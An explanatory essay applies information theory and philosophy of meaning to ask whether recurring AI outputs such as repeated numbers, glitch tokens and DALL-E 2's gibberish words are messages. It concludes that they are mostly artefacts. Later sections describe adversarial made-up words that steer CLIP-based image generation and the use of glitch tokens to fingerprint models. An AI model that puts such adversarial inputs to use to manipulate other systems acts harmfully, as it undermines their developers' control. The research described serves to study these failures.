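# When recurring patterns in AI outputs are, and are not, communication

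## What a channel needs, and why repetition does not supply it

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, often repeat odd outputs. A chatbot may give the same "random" number nearly every time someone asks for one. A language model may make the same mistake with a particular word on every attempt, and an image generator may draw birds whenever a prompt contains a certain string of nonsense letters. Some people take these patterns for messages, such as a code, a private language, or an attempt by something inside the model to make itself known. Others take them for by-products of how engineers built and trained the system. Deciding between these readings requires some knowledge of how the models work, some information theory (the mathematics of how much a receiver can learn from what arrives), and a view on the old philosophical question of what it is for one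 thing to mean another.

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a whole number from 1 to 32 in ten separate conversations, gets 17 every time, and suspects a message. She can rule out luck, because if the chatbot picked evenly among the 32 numbers, the nine later answers would all match the first about once in 35 trillion tries. But many things other than luck can produce repetition without a message. A loaded die, for example, lands on six far too often without anyone using it to communicate.

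### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. A fixed procedure, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model reads it. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred draws.

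In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, treated a source of text as a process that picks one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the symbols already picked. To make samples by hand, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, then opened it at another page, read until that letter appeared, and wrote down the letter after it. A similar procedure with whole words produced a passage containing the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable as English. The order of the words came from the statistics of the book, and nobody meant anything by the phrase.

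A modern language model takes account of thousands of preceding words, while Shannon's procedure used only one, and it gets its probabilities from a neural network instead of a book. Its text is much better. Shannon's phrase shows that a loop of this kind can produce readable, orderly text without anyone having put a message in, but it does not prove that a language model's output is also empty.

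The reader who got ten 17s started each conversation with the same model and the same request, so the probabilities were the same each time, provided the chatbot carried no notes from one conversation to the next. If the model gives 17 a probability of 0.95, ten 17s in a row will come up about 60% of the time. Her ten answers are repeated draws from one lopsided distribution, so they don't corroborate each other as ten separate witnesses would. Something in the training made the distribution lopsided, but the answers don't show what. An artefact is a recurring feature that the training, the tokenizer or the sampling explains without any message, and on the evidence so far her 17s could easily be one.

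### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineer's problem. He focused on the fact that the actual message is one "selected from a set of possible messages", so information in his sense requires more than one possible message. The designer of a telegraph line, for example, does not know which message a customer will hand in, and has to make the line work for all of them.

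Entropy measures the uncertainty about which alternative will occur. If an outcome Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over all possible values and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Shannon's example of the teletype, with 32 symbols, comes to 5 bits per symbol when all are equally likely, because 32 is 2 multiplied by itself five times. Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and it is zero only when one outcome is certain. The chatbot that gives 17 with probability 0.95, and shares the remaining 0.05 evenly among the other 31 numbers, has an entropy of about half a bit.

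A source can have high entropy without conveying anything. Shannon imagined a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second through noise so heavy that the digits received are independent of the digits sent. About half would still be correct by chance. Counting the correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits per second, although the receiver would do equally well by flipping a coin. Shannon instead calculated the rate by subtracting the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent from the entropy of the source, which gives zero in this case.

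Let X stand for the sender's variable, meaning the fact, state or choice that a message is supposed to convey, and let Y stand for the output. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who already knows X. Then

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Shannon gave this formula in a different notation and called the quantity the rate of transmission. Later writers call it mutual information. It is the average number of bits the output conveys about the sender's variable. It also equals H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which the receiver's uncertainty about X falls once she sees Y, and it never exceeds H(X) or H(Y). A channel is therefore an arrangement in which the output varies with the sender's variable, so that a receiver can learn about the variable from the output.

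The reader sent the same request ten times under the same conditions. If there is a sender's variable X at all, it presumably kept one value throughout, and her ten 17s are evidence that the output Y hardly varies for that value. They suggest that H(Y|X) is small. But H(Y|X) is zero both for a noiseless channel and for a machine that can only print 17. The two differ in H(Y), the spread of outputs as X runs through its possible values, and she has no data on H(Y) because she never changed anything. A hundred more repetitions would not help, because she needs to know whether Y changes when X changes.

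She might reply that the hidden variable could have been changing without her knowledge. But that would weaken the case for a message, because an output that stays the same while the variable changes conveys nothing about it.

Shannon noted that a receiver can undo distortion if each transmitted signal always produces the same received signal and no two transmitted signals produce the same one. Perfect consistency is therefore harmless, and even helpful, when different inputs produce different outputs. A machine that turns every input into 17 is also perfectly consistent, but nobody can recover the input from its output.

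### Four senders with one bit to convey

For example, suppose the sender is equally likely to be in state A or state B, so there is exactly 1 bit to convey. The output is always a whole number from 1 to 32.

The first sender is as consistent as possible, producing 17 in both state A and state B. Its output has zero entropy whether or not the state is known, so it carries 0 − 0 = 0 bits of information about the state.

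The second produces a number drawn at random from all 32 with equal probability, whatever the state. The output has 5 bits of entropy, all from the random draw. Knowing the state does not reduce uncertainty about the number, so H(Y|X) is also 5 bits and the mutual information is again zero.

The third sender's output depends on its state. In state A it sends one of the 16 odd numbers, each equally likely, and in state B one of the 16 even numbers. To someone who doesn't know the state, all 32 numbers are still equally likely, so the entropy is 5 bits. To someone who knows the state, only 16 numbers are possible, so the entropy is 4 bits. The difference of 1 bit is the information the output carries about the state, and it is enough to identify the state completely.

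The fourth sender is a noisy version of the third. It produces a number of the right parity (odd for A, even for B) three times in four and of the wrong parity otherwise. Knowing the state now leaves 4 bits of uncertainty about which of 16 numbers it will be, plus about 0.81 bits about whether the parity will be right. The mutual information is 5 − 4.81, or about 0.19 bits. It is this low because a coin would be right half the time while conveying nothing, and because the receiver does not know which numbers have the wrong parity. Errors generally reduce the information conveyed by more than their frequency suggests. In Shannon's example, a line that carries 1,000 digits per second, with one in a hundred arriving wrong, conveys 919 bits per second rather than 990.

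| Output | H(Y) | H(Y\|X) | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any number from 1 to 32, whatever the state | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Odd in state A, even in state B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Right parity 75% of the time | 5 | 4.81 | 0.19 |

Ten outputs from the third sender in state A might run 9, 23, 5, 31, 11, 3, 27, 19, 7, 15. Most people would find that list unremarkable, though some would notice that every number is odd. The same people would find ten 17s from the first sender strange, although those convey nothing and the unremarkable list conveys everything there is to convey. The feeling of strangeness is a bad guide here because it responds to low entropy, which can go with any amount of ignorance about the sender.

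Repetition can make a weak channel more reliable, but it doesn't help when the output does not depend on the state. Shannon observed that a receiver can make errors very rare by comparing many received versions of one message. If a person collects eleven numbers from the fourth sender, all produced in the same state, and guesses the state from whether most of them are odd or even, she will be right about 97% of the time. With eleven numbers from the first sender, she will still be right only 50% of the time.

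A message also does not need to be repeated. *Signals that make a Difference*, by Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, uses the example of the lanterns of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church agreed with Paul Revere to hang one lantern in the steeple if the British army approached by land and two if it came by sea. If the two routes were equally likely beforehand, the lanterns conveyed 1 bit in a single night. The British came by sea, and the two lanterns were informative because the sexton would have hung only one if they had come by land.

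### Information that nobody sent

So far the formula has shown when an output conveys nothing. A positive result needs more care because mutual information measures association. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show what causes what.

Calcott and colleagues illustrate this with a simple organism. A sensor detects whether some feature of the environment is present and switches an internal signal on or off, and the signal switches a behaviour on or off. They then add a second line, which the sensor switches together with the first but which connects to nothing. If the feature is present a fifth of the time, each line carries about 0.72 bits of information about the behaviour. A predator could predict the behaviour equally well by observing either line, even though the useless line has no effect on it. To tell the two lines apart, Calcott and colleagues propose measuring mutual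 information while an experimenter, rather than the sensor, sets the signal. The measure stays at 0.72 bits for the working line, because setting it changes the behaviour, and drops to zero for the useless line, because setting it changes nothing.

The same precaution applies to claims about chatbots. Suppose a user believes that a chatbot slips in the word "tide" whenever it is sad, and she judges its sadness by how gloomy its other sentences are. She may well find a correlation, but her own gloomy request could have made both "tide" and the gloomy sentences more likely, just as the sensor switches both lines. To test whether the supposed state affects the word, someone would have to change the state while keeping the request the same.

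Even a real causal dependence is not enough for communication. Biologists distinguish cues from signals. A cue carries information to an observer but did not arise in order to inform. A deer's limp, for example, gives a wolf good evidence of an easy meal. John Maynard Smith and David Harper set a stricter condition for signals in *Animal Signals* (2003). A signal must change the behaviour of other organisms, must have evolved because of that effect, and must work because the receivers have evolved a response to it. A limp may give the wolf as much information as a signal would, but it is a cue because it does not exist for its effect on wolves.

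Artefacts can be cues. Imagine that one company's chatbot nearly always answers 17 and a rival's nearly always answers 23. A person who does not know which of the two she is using can find out by asking for a number. The variable is now the identity of the model, and the mutual information between it and the output is well above zero. This is consistent with the result for the first sender, whose output was the same in every state under consideration, because a claim about information is incomplete until someone names the variable. Someone who compares models may learn a good deal from the reader's ten 17s about how a company trained its model, but that is quite different from the message the reader suspected.

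In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) drew a related distinction between natural and nonnatural meaning. His example of natural meaning is "Those spots mean measles". Nobody can consistently add that the patient hasn't got measles, and nobody means anything by a rash. His example of nonnatural meaning is that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. Here one can consistently add that the bus isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake, and the example supports the conclusion that the conductor meant something by ringing the bell. *Information without truth* describes the same contrast in terms of how each sign informs, the spots through a reliable physical correlation and the bell through a convention.

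Grice argued that meaning something in the second way takes more than an intention to produce a belief. A murderer who drops another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to conclude that the other man did it, but he does not mean that by the handkerchief. Grice proposed that the speaker must intend to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. He compared showing a man a photograph of his wife with someone else and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would inform the man even if he found it by accident, but the drawing informs him only if he thinks the person who drew it was trying to inform him and not just doodling.

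By this standard, a hidden message from a chatbot would require an intention, an expectation that a reader will recognise it, and a reliance on that recognition. If Grice's account were the only one, any argument over hidden messages would become one over whether language models have intentions. But Grice was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, even though he found it very unnatural to say that the city corporation meant it by that particular change. He still saw "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions" here, and the obvious place to look for them is the design of the lights.

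Other accounts of meaning do without intention. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, holds that "all meaning is natural meaning". He agrees that Grice noticed a real difference, but takes it to be a difference between conventional and non-conventional meaning. He argues that evolution and learning can produce conventions without minds. Bacteria, for example, have signalling systems. His models use a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes a randomly chosen state and sends a signal, and a receiver, who sees only the signal, picks an act. Both get a reward if the act suits the state. The signals have no meaning at the start.

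One version needs no intelligence and can be run with urns of coloured balls. The sender has an urn for each of two states and chooses between two signals by drawing a ball from the urn for the current state. The receiver has an urn for each signal and chooses between two acts in the same way. After a success, each adds another ball of the colour just drawn to the urn it came from, which makes the same combination more likely next time. After a failure, nothing changes. Skyrms reports a proof that with two equally likely states this process leads to a perfect signalling system with probability one. The colour of the sender's ball carries no reliable information about the state at first but eventually carries the full bit, although neither party ever had an intention or knew that it was playing a game.

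An output can meet the requirement that a message be "meant to convey" something even if the machine has no mind. A designer's purpose can be enough. If a company builds a mark into its chatbot's text so that a detector can recognise the text later, the company's purpose makes the mark a signal. Selection can also be enough, and training a language model is a kind of selection process because it strengthens some outputs and weakens others. A pattern that training favoured because of what some receiver learned from it would have a fair claim to be a signal, but one favoured for another reason, such as raters liking how it sounded, would not. Telling these cases apart requires examining the pattern's history, but that matters only if the output varies with the supposed variable. Otherwise, there is no information for anyone to have intended or for training to have selected.

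### A sender with only one thing to say

A good objection is that mutual information fails to detect the most urgent messages. Suppose a sender always wants to say the same thing, such as "I am here" or "help me". Its output will be constant, so the formula will return zero bits and the receiver will dismiss a sincere message as an artefact.

The best case for the objection is a night watchman who calls "All's well" every hour. His call never changes, but the town learns something from it because a watchman who was ill, drunk or dead would not call. Silence is also a possible output, so the output is not constant. Suppose, for simplicity, that he calls once a night, that all is well on 99 nights in 100, and that he is silent on the remaining night. The arrangement then conveys about 0.08 bits per night on average. Each call contributes about 0.0145 bits and a night of silence more than 6,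 but the silence is informative only because he calls on the other nights.

If the watchman were replaced by a recording that plays every night regardless of what happens, a thousand good nights would sound exactly the same. A listener could not tell the two apart on those nights, however many there were, because they differ only on bad nights. The forum post *Information is a Counterfactual Property* makes the same point with a lamp that is supposed to let a friend know whether there is a road at the end of a field. If the lamp is stuck on, the light that reaches the friend is physically identical to the light from a working lamp, but he learns nothing from it because he would have seen it whatever lay at the end of the field.

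To complete the objection, whoever claims that a constant output is a message has to name a state in which the output would have been different. This is easy for the watchman but impossible for a sender who would produce the same words in every possible state, however sincere that sender is. Calcott and colleagues note that an intermediary in a chain of signals who "always does the same thing" transmits no information. A later chapter of Skyrms's *Signals* describes a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. The receiver is not making a mistake, because she has no reason to respond to a signal that would have come whatever the state.

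This also applies to longer or more intricate messages. If a chatbot produced the same cryptic forty-word poem in every conversation, many people would find that harder to dismiss than a 17. Shannon considered a machine that computes the successive digits of π. The digits look irregular and never end, but the machine can produce only this one sequence, so its entropy is zero. No channel is needed to send the sequence elsewhere, because the person there can build a second machine. The poem may have an interesting origin in the training text, but however intricate it is, it is still the only possible output.

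The requirement that the output would have differed in some other state needs careful wording. *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008) argues that an account of information based on such conditionals wrongly excludes genuine cases of information transmission. The fourth sender above shows how a strict version can go wrong. Suppose it is in state A and produces an odd number. In state B it produces an odd number one time in four, so it is false that the output would definitely have been even. The odd number is still evidence for state A. It is therefore enough that the probabilities of the outputs would have differed, which is also all that the formula for mutual information requires.

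Nobody can switch a model's experiences on and off to see whether a recurring phrase depends on them, even if there is a fact of the matter about whether it has any. A person who reads the phrase as testimony of an inner life still needs a contrast with a model that lacks one. Calcott and colleagues describe Skyrms's measure of the information in a single signal, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a state's probability after the signal to its probability before. If a model without experiences, trained on the same text, would be just as likely to produce the phrase, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The phrase should then change nobody's opinion, including that of someone who already thought the model had experiences. Anyone who treats the phrase as evidence of experiences therefore has to give a reason why a model without them would be less likely to produce it.

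The same goes for the ten 17s. Someone who takes them for a plea for help should be able to say what the chatbot would answer if it needed no help. If they say it would give some other number, or no favourite number, they have named a sender's variable, and others can look for ways to vary it. If they say it would still give 17, they could not have learned of the plea from the number.

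## Glitch tokens: the same wrong word every time

In January 2023, when people asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it usually replied "distribute", even if they asked again. It could repeat almost anything else, including nonsense, so it was easy to suspect that "distribute" stood for something.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe discovering the effect by accident at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A language model stores each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins were sorting the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early generations of OpenAI's models, into clusters of similar vectors. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few strings kept turning up for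 unrelated clusters, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They found nothing substantial about the strings on the web, so they asked ChatGPT about them and found that it could not repeat them.

Several of the wrong answers were as stable as "distribute". ChatGPT returned "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and "reception" for " guiActiveUn" over many attempts. An older model, davinci-instruct-beta, gave more varied and alarming answers. It claimed not to have heard the question, spelled out unrelated words, or produced insults, such as "You're a jerk" in response to a request for "StreamerBot". For " petertodd" it spelled, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Some of these answers changed between attempts even at temperature zero, a setting that should always pick the most probable token.

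To find more such strings, Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat every one of the 50,257 tokens. They then gave ChatGPT the few thousand it had failed to repeat, in lists of 50, and found 374 that neither model handled properly. They classed about 133 as "truly weird". Many of the rest were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website".

The failures depended on particular tokens, not on unfamiliar text in general. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, tested three models that use the same tokens. Each prompt showed three strings, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a fourth string for the model to copy. GPT-J, an open model, copied only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but it copied all of 100 English words and all of 100 random strings of letters and digits. The smallest GPT-2 model copied 18 of the anomalous tokens, 82 of the words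 and 89 of the random strings. The largest GPT-2 model copied 43, 98 and 94. A change of one letter could remove the failure, and Watkins told a reporter for Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* that an earlier GPT-3 model would have repeated "streamer clot" perfectly.

### How a string becomes unrepeatable

The usual explanation begins with the tokenizer, which developers build before they train the model. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Because the program only counts, a username that occurs tens of thousands of times in the sample can get its own token just as an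 English word can.

The developers may then train the model on different text. Rumbelow told Vice that OpenAI had probably built the tokenizer from "quite raw data", including odd Reddit material and the hidden code of websites, and had trained the model on more carefully chosen text. OpenAI did not answer Vice's request for comment, so this part of the explanation is an inference from the strings themselves.

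At the start of training, every token's vector consists of random numbers. Each time a token occurs in the training text, the training program adjusts its vector slightly to improve the model's predictions. After enough occurrences, the vector for " Tuesday" will probably lie near those of the other weekdays. A token that almost never occurs gets almost no adjustments, so its vector stays near its random starting point. Researchers call such tokens under-trained, and the ones that cause strange behaviour are popularly called "glitch tokens".

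A person can copy an unknown word letter by letter, but the model cannot do this with " SolidGoldMagikarp" because it receives a single vector and no letters. A random string is easier because the tokenizer cuts it into short tokens with well-trained vectors, which the model can copy in order. The tokenizer also cuts up " SolidGoldMagikarp" if someone changes one letter, because the vocabulary has no single token for the altered string, and the model can then copy the pieces.

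Even if the model could identify the string in the request, it would still be unlikely to write it. A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct next token, so training keeps lowering the probability the model gives it in every context.

This explains why the model fails, but not why it answers "distribute". *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, a forum post from February 2023, offers what it describes as a rough guess. An under-trained vector may happen to lie near the vectors of some ordinary concept, so the model processes it as a word for that concept. The guess fits the answers of related models, which gave "distribute" and "disperse", two words that mean nearly the same thing. But OpenAI had not published GPT-3's vectors, so outsiders could not check where this one lay.

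Researchers could inspect the token vectors of some models. In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2 model, the anomalous tokens lay unusually close to the centre of the whole vocabulary, but in the largest GPT-2 model they tended to lie unusually far from it, so closeness to the centre cannot be the general cause. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of davinci-instruct-beta's answers in their tests contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without difficulty. They had no explanation for how often it appeared.

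The insults and laments are harder to explain by this mechanism than a wrong word is. Presumably the model, with nothing usable to copy, continued the text with something that could follow such a request, such as a refusal or a retort. That account is loose, and Rumbelow herself told Vice that the lack of training did not fully explain the weirdness. Still, anyone who reads the line about a world of madness as a complaint has to explain why the model would complain when asked to repeat a glitch token but not when asked to repeat an ordinary word such as "Tuesday".

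### Where the strange names came from

Several of the strings were the usernames of members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people take turns posting the next whole number. By early 2023 they had nearly reached five million. Watkins told Vice that six of the tokens were the names of people in the top ten of the forum's hall of fame. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) linked that token to a user with 163,477 posts there. GPT-4, a newer model than those Rumbelow and Watkins had studied, read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Posts that contain only a number do little to teach a model English, so a developer would have good reason to leave them out of the training text after the tokenizer had counted the names.

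Other strings came from software. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "inventoryQuantity" look like labels from the code of a shopping website. A reader of the original post claimed to have run "TPPStreamerBot", a program that posted updates about a game of Pokémon played collectively online.

The forum post *Glitch token catalog* traced many of the remaining strings by searching for every token in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. The string "UCHIJ" appeared in only 5 of 20,610 files, always as part of a longer string in crash reports from the game Minecraft. "EStreamFrame" appeared in none, but the search for its origin led to a software library for the games service Steam. Several tokens were long runs of "ÃÂ", which result from a common text-encoding error. These tokens apparently exist because a single website contained more than 600,000 such characters. "?????-?????-"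 appeared nowhere, and its source remains unknown.

Some under-trained tokens are by-products of the merging procedure, so no unusual source text is needed to explain them. The vocabulary contains " practitioner" and also " practition", which the procedure seems to have made as a step toward the longer token. The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever it can, so the shorter one appears only in misspellings and words broken across lines. *Glitch token catalog* found " practition" in just 13 files. "GoldMagikarp" is another such by-product, since it is part of " SolidGoldMagikarp".

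The catalogue also contains an exception, the token ".[", which appeared in 20,604 of the 20,610 files but still behaved like a glitch token. A count of files does not show how often a token occurs within each one, but ".[" was clearly not absent from the text. The catalogue's proposed explanation is that rarity matters less than whether a token helps to predict what comes next. If it usually doesn't, the model learns during training to give it little weight. Lack of training thus explains most of the known cases, but perhaps not all.

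### Finding under-trained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins had to sift their list partly by hand. Land and Bartolo (2024) set out a more systematic, three-step method in *Fishing for Magikarp*.

The first step is to analyse the tokenizer. Some vocabulary entries are only parts of a character, and others can never occur because the tokenizer always splits the relevant text another way. Asking a model to repeat such an entry would not be a fair test, so these entries have to be separated from ordinary tokens.

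The second step uses the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Many vocabularies include reserve entries that never occur in any text, and their vectors show what an unused token looks like in that model. Land and Bartolo average these vectors and rank the other tokens by how similar their vectors are to the average. Unused tokens have similar output vectors because training has pushed all their probabilities down in the same way. The ranking produces a list of suspect tokens without any need to prompt the model.

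In the third step, they prompt the model to repeat each suspected token, and they confirm the token as under-trained only if the model gives it a very low probability. This excludes tokens whose vectors look unusual but which work normally.

Land and Bartolo applied the method to a wide range of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and typically found that between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained, or 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. They found more such tokens in GPT-J than in GPT-2. The mismatch explanation predicts this result, because GPT-J's developers reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained the model on different text.

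The weights of commercial models are usually secret, so outsiders have to rely on prompting. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) used only the paid access available to any customer to look for tokens that left GPT-4 with low confidence in its next token. It reported 413 major and 65 minor anomalies, roughly 0.5% of a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

Newer models have since replaced the ones described above, and OpenAI patched ChatGPT within weeks of the first reports, but later models also have under-trained tokens. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, drew attention to a survey of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When asked to repeat " Nameeee", they responded as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three code-writing models. In one of them, StarCoder2, 44% of the under-trained tokens came from variable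 names or parts of them, which suggests that a few large software projects had dominated the tokenizer's sample, much as the counters had dominated an earlier one.

The best evidence about the cause comes from *MUTANT* (2025), which compared two small Llama models whose tokenizers were built from the same text and shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one tokenizer kept adding word fragments, while the other added sequences of several words. The second model had far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of unused entries. The comparison relied on the vectors and did not check each token by prompting, but it shows that how a tokenizer is built, before the model is trained, can create or prevent tokens that later look under-trained.

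Researchers were still working on remedies in October 2026. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing glitch tokens without retraining the model by having the tokenizer split the affected text differently. The evidence is better for open models than for the leading commercial ones, because only companies with access to the commercial models' weights can apply Land and Bartolo's full method to them.

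### What "distribute" gave away

The stable wrong word helped people who wanted to know how OpenAI's models were related. On 2 February 2023, the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reported that when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute" and text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse". OpenAI had made both text-davinci models from the same base model, code-davinci-002, by instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The base model, trained only to continue text, often produced both words.

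*Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023) measured this by asking each model to repeat the string and recording the probabilities of the first token of the answer. "Disperse" begins with the token "dis" and "distribute" with "dist".

| Model | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base model) | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.99% | below 0.000001% |
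| text-davinci-003 | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| davinci (an older base model) | 0.04% | 0.003% |

Suppose an observer knows she is using either text-davinci-002 or text-davinci-003 and thinks the two equally likely. With the probabilities in the table, the first token of one answer gives her about 0.99 of the 1 bit she needs to identify the model.

Repetition helps the observer if the base model, code-davinci-002, is also a candidate. That model begins its answer with "dis" about a third of the time, so a single "dis" does not rule it out. But it would do so ten times in a row only about once in 88,000 tries, so ten such answers point strongly to text-davinci-002. Unlike the reader with her ten 17s, the observer has specified the candidate models and knows how often each would give the answer she got.

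So the word carries information, but nothing suggests that anyone sent it. It is a cue, like the deer's limp. Both words were already the base model's most likely answers, which is good evidence for this. Further training made one of them dominant in text-davinci-002 and the other in text-davinci-003, probably as a side effect of making the models' answers less varied in general. If OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-003 to answer "distribute" to help the company recognise stolen copies, the word would have been a signal. The probabilities could have been exactly the same, so an observer who saw only the answers could not tell which had happened.

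The fingerprint also worked less well for other models. The forum post's method was to take the word each instruction-tuned model favoured and check which base model gave it an unusually high probability. The match for text-curie-001 was clear, because the base model curie gave the favoured token a probability of 2.8% and no other base model gave it more than 0.01%. The evidence for text-ada-001 was weak, with 0.30% for the best match and 0.20% for the runner-up. Text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta matched none of the base models well. One commenter warned that such a method needs testing on models whose ancestry is already known, to find out how often it gives a false match or misses a true one.

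Even the best-known result had an exception. Landymore (2023), in *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Breaks ChatGPT*, reported that when the news site Futurism tried " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT explained the word "disperse". OpenAI may have been running a different version by then, or the sampling may have picked the less likely word. ChatGPT's answers did change over time. At first it repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", but a couple of weeks later it answered "406". An observer who relied on an old list of answers could therefore have mistaken an updated ChatGPT for a different model.

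## DALL-E 2's gibberish words for birds and vegetables

At the end of May 2022, Giannis Daras, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that "DALLE-2 has a secret language", as Futurism's *Speak to Me* reported. DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI had introduced that spring, put nonsense words in its pictures and drew fitting pictures when someone typed those words back in. These words looked much more like a language than glitch tokens, which were strings that a model could not write.

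DALL-E 2 often produced gibberish when asked for a sign or a caption. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) used this gibberish as prompts. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", read two strings off the resulting image, and entered each separately. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the farmers might have been talking about birds that interfered with their vegetables. Repeating the experiment gave them "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to mean bugs or pests. A request for two whales talking about food gave them "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", which produced seafood.

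The bird string also worked inside longer prompts. It produced cartoon birds in a prompt for a cartoon, although in some styles it produced flying insects instead. A prompt with the bird string and the bug phrase on either side of the word "eating" produced some images of birds eating bugs.

Daras and Dimakis also reported failures. Only about half the images for the bug phrase showed bugs or pests, and most of the rest showed other animals. Some of the strings they read off images gave unrelated pictures when they used them as prompts. Finding robust strings took a lot of experimentation.

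### Reading a word and writing it

The phrase "secret language" implies both that DALL-E 2 reliably draws birds when a person types "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and that it writes those words to convey birds. The first can be true without the second, just as a dog can run to the door at the word "walk" without being able to say it. A language needs both abilities, because its users write a word to mean the same thing they understand when they read it.

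The two claims also concern different channels. In the reading claim, the sender is the person who types the string, and the pictures vary with what she types, just as they do when she types English. In the writing claim, the sender is DALL-E 2, and the text in its pictures would have to vary with whether the picture is about birds. Someone could type "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a thousand times and get birds every time without learning when DALL-E 2 writes it.

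The evidence for the reading claim is fairly good, at least for the bird string, and even critics accepted it. The AI researcher Joscha Bach wrote that the effect was "not a hoax". The philosopher Raphaël Millière agreed that the string seemed consistently linked to birds, though perhaps less robustly than the English word "bird".

The bug phrase was less reliable. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, the research analyst Benjamin Hilton got sea-related things when he added "3D render" to it, and grandmothers when he added "cartoons". An English word for bugs would presumably still have produced bugs in both cases.

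### Why the string yields birds

Like a language model, DALL-E 2 receives a prompt as tokens rather than letters. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match captions with pictures, turns the tokens into vectors. The rest of the system starts with random visual noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits those vectors. An invented word usually splits into several familiar tokens, as random strings do in a language model. DALL-E 2 could not reply that it didn't understand, as an article in The Conversation pointed out in June 2022, so it always drew something.

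Daras and Dimakis conjectured that their strings were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning inputs that look like nonsense to people but get a specific response from the model. If so, the encoder gives "Apoploe vesrreaitais" a vector close to the one for "bird". Daras and Dimakis could not check this because they could only send prompts and look at the results.

The conjecture would explain the birds, but not why a nonsense string should have a vector there. Millière (2022) proposed a reason in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae* are the Latin names of two bird families, the swifts and the weavers. CLIP's tokenizer splits both names into pieces, and "Apoploe" contains the first piece of each, apparently "apo" and "plo". If the training data often paired those pieces with pictures of birds, a word made from both would tend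 to produce birds. Millière thought this might account for at least part of the effect.

Millière supported the idea by making up words of his own. He assembled "uccoisegeljaros" from the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for birds (*Vögel*, *uccelli*, *oiseaux*, *pájaros*), and DALL-E 2 drew birds. "Farpapmaripterling", made from words for butterfly, produced butterflies. He had correctly predicted from the mechanism what these words would produce. This is good evidence for the reading claim, but it also weakens the link to the writing claim, because the words worked without coming from DALL-E 2's own lettering.

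Besides shared pieces, the general look of a word matters. Millière found that invented names in the style of Latin species names reliably produced organisms. "Watosus swimensis" gave aquatic animals and "flyosus wingensis" gave flying insects. "Woldenbüchel", a made-up place name, gave scenes like a German or Austrian village. Hilton had earlier said that the birds produced by "Apoploe vesrreaitais" were probably random chance, but allowed that they might have appeared because the string looked like a species name. People also give nonsense words somewhat predictable meanings, according to psychological research cited in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues, 2024).

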